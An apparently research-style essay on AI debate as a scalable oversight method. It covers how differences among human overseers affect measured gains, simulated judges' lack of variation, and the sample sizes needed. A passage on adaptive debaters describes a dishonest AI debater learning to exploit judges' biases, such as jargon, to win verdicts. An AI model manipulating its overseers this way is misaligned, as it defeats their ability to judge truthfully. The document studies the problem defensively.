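Language models and human overseers differ in what they already know. Without instilled beliefs, most of the larger models in Carro's experiment started at 85% or higher on questions where people started at around 50%. Debate can therefore add little, and prompting a model to believe something false doesn't make it ignorant. Hiding an article from the judge works better, but the experiment then tests whether debaters can pass on information, which is only part of what overseers need from them.

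Models may also share blind spots with each other, as Shi and colleagues found, and with the models they judge. In a small test, Wang showed a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled Llama, but those that had fooled the stronger ones sometimes did. So a mistake that fools a good judge may be more likely to fool a different one. In the persona experiment, GPT-4o was both debater and judge, which makes shared errors especially hard to rule out.

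#### Too little variation

The most serious worry for research on differences between overseers is that simulated people are too alike. Several recent tests have compared the spread of models' answers with that of human answers, but they used surveys and social science experiments, not oversight tasks.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated respondents with real answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs and morals. The simulated answers always varied less than the real ones. On average, they kept 23% or 24% of the real standard deviation, depending on the sampling method, but on homosexuality, a contested issue in Singapore, they kept roughly two-thirds of the variation. The models may reproduce disagreement mainly where they have learned that people disagree.

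*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found a less extreme version of the problem in a model fine-tuned on social science data. On a typical outcome, the standard deviation of the model's answers was 49% of the human one, and the model's answers varied less than the human answers on 92% of outcomes. For 28 outcomes, the model gave every simulated person the same answer. In another dataset, its largest errors were mostly on the items where people disagreed most, as would happen if it predicted the average person each time. Such a model can predict the average correctly while providing almost no information about individuals.

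If simulated judges' accuracy were compressed in the same way, researchers who used them to plan a human experiment would recruit too few people. In the earlier example with 20 judgements per person, the design effect was 1.9. With half the spread it would be 1.2, and with a quarter 1.06, so the judgements would look almost independent. Running the same model more often wouldn't correct this, because it would only add judgements from the same overseer.

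Better training might help models imitate human overseers. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned models on the whole distribution of answers to international surveys, after which the simulated answers matched real ones more closely. Doing the same for oversight would require many human verdicts on the same debates, including wrong verdicts, and several verdicts from each judge. The human debate experiments have collected little such data.

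## Whether reported gains carry over to other overseers

A developer considering debate needs to know how well it would work for the people who would judge. Most of the human evidence comes from Prolific participants, freelancers and student debaters, and language models are poor stand-ins for other people. The developer therefore has to extrapolate from those groups to the intended judges.

### Who evaluates AI outputs in practice

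Alignment training uses human judgements at every stage, from choosing the training data to supervising AI systems in use, and different people make these judgements at different stages. Voudouris and colleagues call the properties of these judgements "strikingly under-examined".

Crowdworkers still do much of the routine work. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, workers from data platforms choose between outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The card's two-sentence section on these workers doesn't give their number or qualifications.

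Developers also pay specialists such as lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, pays about 30,000 people by the hour, including financial consultants, cooks and osteopaths, as Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports. Mercor says in Fast Company Middle East that they earn more than $85 an hour on average. Judges in the detective-story experiment earned about $18 an hour.

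Staff at AI labs also judge model outputs. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, with some help from outside experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that looks for misaligned behaviour and pages people who can stop the model's work. UK AISI warns that people who audit AI systems in this way may not know the code they are reviewing and may struggle to pay attention because nearly everything they see is fine. In most debate and consultancy experiments, by contrast, half the answers are wrong.

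Finally, OpenAI may train on ordinary users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-5.6 lists users, human trainers and researchers together as sources of training data, but does not specify how much each group contributes.

| Group | Closest pool in experiments | Main differences |
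|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Surge AI and Prolific participants | developers train models on their choices |
| Contracted specialists | freelancers in *Confirmation bias* | few of the freelancers had worked in the field they were judging |
| Laboratory staff | Michael and colleagues' judges, six of whom were on the research team | those judges read debates about stories, and wrong answers were common |
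| Ordinary users | PRISM participants | PRISM has no answer key, so it can't measure a protocol gain |

### Averaging over types of overseer

If an experiment has measured the gain for each type of overseer, the expected gain in a new pool is the average of those gains, weighted by how common each type is in the new pool:

gain(new pool) = Σ (share of type k in the new pool) × (gain of type k in the experiment)

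*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. Both gains are measured from accuracy after consultancy to accuracy after debate, so they share a baseline and it makes sense to average them.

| | 80% mainstream, 20% sceptical | 20% mainstream, 80% sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate | 70.7% | 69.4% |
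| Accuracy after consultancy | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| Advantage of debate | 13.1 points | 6.8 points |

These figures are too uncertain to use as forecasts. Even if all the sessions were independent, the 95% intervals would run from about 6 to 20 points for the first pool and from about 0 to 14 for the second. The interval for the difference between the pools would include zero.

A cautious researcher would move the two groups' estimates closer together before averaging them. For example, if gains in groups like these usually differ by about 6 points, the data support a difference of about 5 points, about half of what the study observed. Averaging the adjusted estimates would then give gains of 11.4 and 8.5 points for the two pools.

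The choice of baseline matters even more. After a debate, both groups improved on their own initial answers by about 7 points, so any mixture of the two would show about the same gain on that measure. The mixture mainly affects the consultancy score, which matters little to a developer who doesn't plan to use consultancy.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to this baseline for a similar reason. Beating consultancy may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. They propose measuring how much better an AI system persuades the judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. If a judge gives 80% probability to a truthful adviser's answer and 60% to a lying adviser's, the difference in log probability is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6) = 0.29. This difference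 doesn't depend on how often the adviser lies.

A rough version of this measure for the COVID-19 judges, based on how often they agreed with each side, gives 0.19 for consultancy and 0.90 for debate among mainstream judges, and 0.43 and 0.80 among sceptics. Debate therefore rewarded truthful arguments about equally in both groups, and the groups differed mainly in how well a lying consultant could do.

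### What the average assumes

The calculation treats overseers of the same type as interchangeable, so it works only if the trait that defines the types captures whatever changes the protocol's effect.

Suppose debate helps only judges who check quotations, and they gain 20 points whatever their beliefs. If 75% of the mainstream judges in a study check quotations and 25% of the sceptics do, the study will find average gains of 15 and 5 points, and belief will seem to be the cause. A company then hires hurried workers, 80% of whom have mainstream beliefs but only 25% of whom check quotations. Weighting the study's results by the workers' beliefs predicts an average gain of 13 points, but the actual gain is 5.

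It is hard to know in advance which trait to use. Age, sex and race are easy to record, but they explained little of the variation among raters in the human-feedback data. A trait that predicts accuracy may also not predict gains. This problem is well known in medicine, where *Osteoarthritis subpopulations and implications for clinical trial design* warns that factors that predict how patients will do don't necessarily predict how much a treatment will help them.

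Adjusting for differences between overseers can predict the gain for a new group only if the questions, the debaters and the adviser's error rate also stay the same. For example, it can't show that a gain measured in debates about short stories would also appear in code review.

### Overseers whom the experiment left out

If no overseers of a given type took part, there is no measured gain for that type to include in the average. This is usually the case for specialists, because sandwiching excludes them by design and researchers running debate experiments look for questions that the judges can't answer.

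Researchers can at best work out limits on the gain for a new pool of overseers. Suppose half of the pool are specialists who score 90% under the baseline, and the other half are non-specialists for whom an experiment found a gain of 10 points. The specialists can gain at most 10 points, so the pool can't gain more than 10. The lower limit is much less helpful. If debate made the specialists doubt some of their right answers and lowered their score by 10 points, the pool would gain nothing.

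Trainees cost less than specialists and have some of the same knowledge, but results from trainees may not carry over to specialists. *Judge AI* (2026) describes a pair of experiments in which they did not. Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges a case based on one from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and found that a sympathetic defendant influenced their decisions. When they repeated the experiment with law students, the students followed precedent more and sympathy swayed them less. A researcher who had tested only students would have underestimated this bias in professional judges.

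Language models wouldn't have revealed the bias either. When *Judge AI* gave models the same task, they ignored sympathy, and in this respect they were more like the students than the judges.

### AI systems that adapt to their overseers

Averaging also assumes that each type's gain stays the same when the pool changes. This is reasonable if the debaters are fixed, but a debater in training learns from its judges' verdicts.

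When debaters train against a pool of judges, the gain for each type of judge can depend on who else is in the pool. Suppose some judges are too impressed by jargon and others by long quotations. With untrained debaters, the first type gains 12 points from debate and the second gains 6, so a pool with 80% of the first type should gain 10.8. A dishonest debater who trains against this pool will learn to use jargon, because that wins the most votes. If the first type now loses 5 points and the second still gains 6, the pool loses 2.8 points. Against a pool with mostly the second type, the debater would learn to use long quotations instead.

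There is little direct evidence on how large this effect would be. The rewritten arguments in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* moved verdicts by 8.6 points without being tailored to individual judges. The researchers point out that tailoring would give more opportunity for manipulation. However, they chose the rewriting styles themselves and didn't test whether a model would learn them in training.

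*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that telling debaters about a simulated judge's persona made almost no difference to the judge's accuracy. This is only mildly reassuring, because both debaters received the description, so the honest one could adapt too, and neither had trained on the judges' verdicts.

A better test would be to train debaters against one pool of overseers and then show their debates to a second pool of similar skill. If the dishonest side wins more often with the first pool, it has probably learned that pool's particular weaknesses. If it wins equally often with both, it may still have learned weaknesses that the two pools share.

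### An experiment that would measure the differences

To find out how gains depend on the overseer, researchers would need to measure skill before the main experiment, using separate questions. Otherwise luck would make low scorers appear to gain more, much as it skews results when researchers drop people for performing poorly. Suppose everyone is right 60% of the time and the protocol does nothing. If the same ten baseline questions are used to group people and to measure their gains, those who got five or fewer right will appear to gain 16 percentage points on average.

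The preliminary questions should include both good and bad advice, so that researchers can measure trust as well as skill. There should also be many questions, to reduce the effect of luck on scores. If luck accounts for half the variance in scores, the difference in gains between high and low scorers will look about 30% smaller than the true difference between skilled and unskilled people, and detecting it will take twice the sample.

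Researchers would then recruit fixed numbers of each type, including specialists, instead of taking whoever signs up. The weighted average corrects for the artificial mixture. Each person would judge several items under every protocol, with different items for each protocol and the order varied. A mixed model could then estimate how much each person gains from a protocol separately from their general skill. One protocol should be a realistic baseline, such as showing people the AI's answer and reasoning.

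Publishing the results for each overseer would let others average over traits that the original researchers hadn't considered. The participants' anonymised responses and all 68 debates from the detective-story experiment are already public, but each participant gave only one verdict, so the data can't show any individual's gain.

The last step is to repeat the experiment with a second pool of overseers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) did something similar for judgements of prose, using 131 lay readers from Prolific as well as 28 expert writers because experts don't represent the usual audience. In an oversight experiment, researchers could also use the first pool's results to predict the second pool's, and publish the prediction before collecting the new data. A wrong prediction would show that they had missed an important trait or that something else about the two experiments differed.

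### The sample needed to detect a difference in gains

Researchers need about four times as many people to detect a difference in gain between two groups as to detect an average gain of the same size. For example, if one group gains 15 points and the other gains 5, the average gain and the difference are both 10 points.

Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains the arithmetic. Let N people each give one verdict, with half of them assigned to each protocol, and let σ be the standard deviation of a verdict. The standard error of the average gain is

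√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

If the people also belong to two equal groups, there are four averages to estimate, each from N/4 people. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' gains is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

When overseers are split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups' gains is twice that of the average gain. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so detecting a difference as large as the average gain, with the same reliability, takes four times as many people. If the difference is half the average gain, as with gains of 12.5 and 7.5 points, it takes 16 times as many.

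*Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) found the same in medicine. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect had only a 29% chance of detecting a difference of the same size between subgroups. The COVID-19 experiment fits this pattern, since its average advantage for debate and the difference between its two groups were both about 10 points, but only the average was statistically significant.

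The experiment can be much smaller if each person makes many judgements under both protocols, although the factor of four remains. The table assumes 70% accuracy, an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and gains that vary within each group with a standard deviation of 10 points. It ignores differences between questions, so the real requirements would be higher. The last column uses the COVID-19 experiment's average of 11 minutes per session.

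| Effect to detect | People giving one verdict each | People giving ten verdicts under each protocol | Judging time with 20 verdicts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain of 10 points | 660 | 40 | 150 hours |
| Difference of 10 points between two groups' gains | 2,600 | 160 | 590 hours |
| Difference of 5 points between two groups' gains | 10,500 | 630 | 2,300 hours |

Differences in gain between specialists and other participants are harder to detect when the groups are unequal. If only a tenth of participants are specialists, detecting a difference as large as the average gain takes about 11 times the sample needed to detect the average gain itself, compared with four times for equal groups. It therefore helps to recruit fixed numbers of each type.

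An experiment that is too small can also mislead people. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has a 10% chance of detecting a difference half that size. When such a study does find a significant difference, its estimate is on average more than three times too large.

The 590 hours of judging would cost about $11,000 at $18 an hour, or about $50,000 at Mercor's average rate for its experts. Neither figure includes recruitment, the preliminary tests or the work of writing questions that are hard even for specialists, and these could easily cost more than the judging. But Mercor says it pays its experts more than $1.5 million a day, so the cost shouldn't deter a large AI company, though it is a more serious obstacle for a university group.

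### Testing only the best available overseers

A developer might reasonably object that most of this is unnecessary. Companies choose their overseers, and for important work they can select the best candidates, train them and pay them well. They don't need to know how much a random Prolific participant gains from debate. An experiment with 40 of the people who would do the job could detect an average gain of 10 points, so the company wouldn't need to measure differences between groups or extrapolate.

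This argument is strong where a small, stable team makes the decisions, such as the staff who respond to alerts at a laboratory. Testing a random sample of that team and the kind of cases they see gives a more relevant result than any weighted average from another pool. Testing untrained people could also lead a developer to reject a protocol that would work well for trained ones.

This argument is much weaker for preference data, which comes partly from large contracted workforces and from users who weren't selected for skill. Developers also have to know who the best overseers are. The people with the highest unaided accuracy may not be the best at using a protocol, and finding out requires some of the measurements that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Teams also change as people leave, while the models they supervise improve. A developer who has tested only excellent overseers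 won't know how far overseers' skill could fall, relative to the task, before the protocol stops helping.

Testing the intended team alongside a much weaker group would be a sensible compromise, because large differences can be detected with smaller samples. If the protocol gives one group 20 points and the other nothing, the difference between the groups is twice the average gain. By Gelman's arithmetic, a sample large enough to detect the average gain can also detect that difference.
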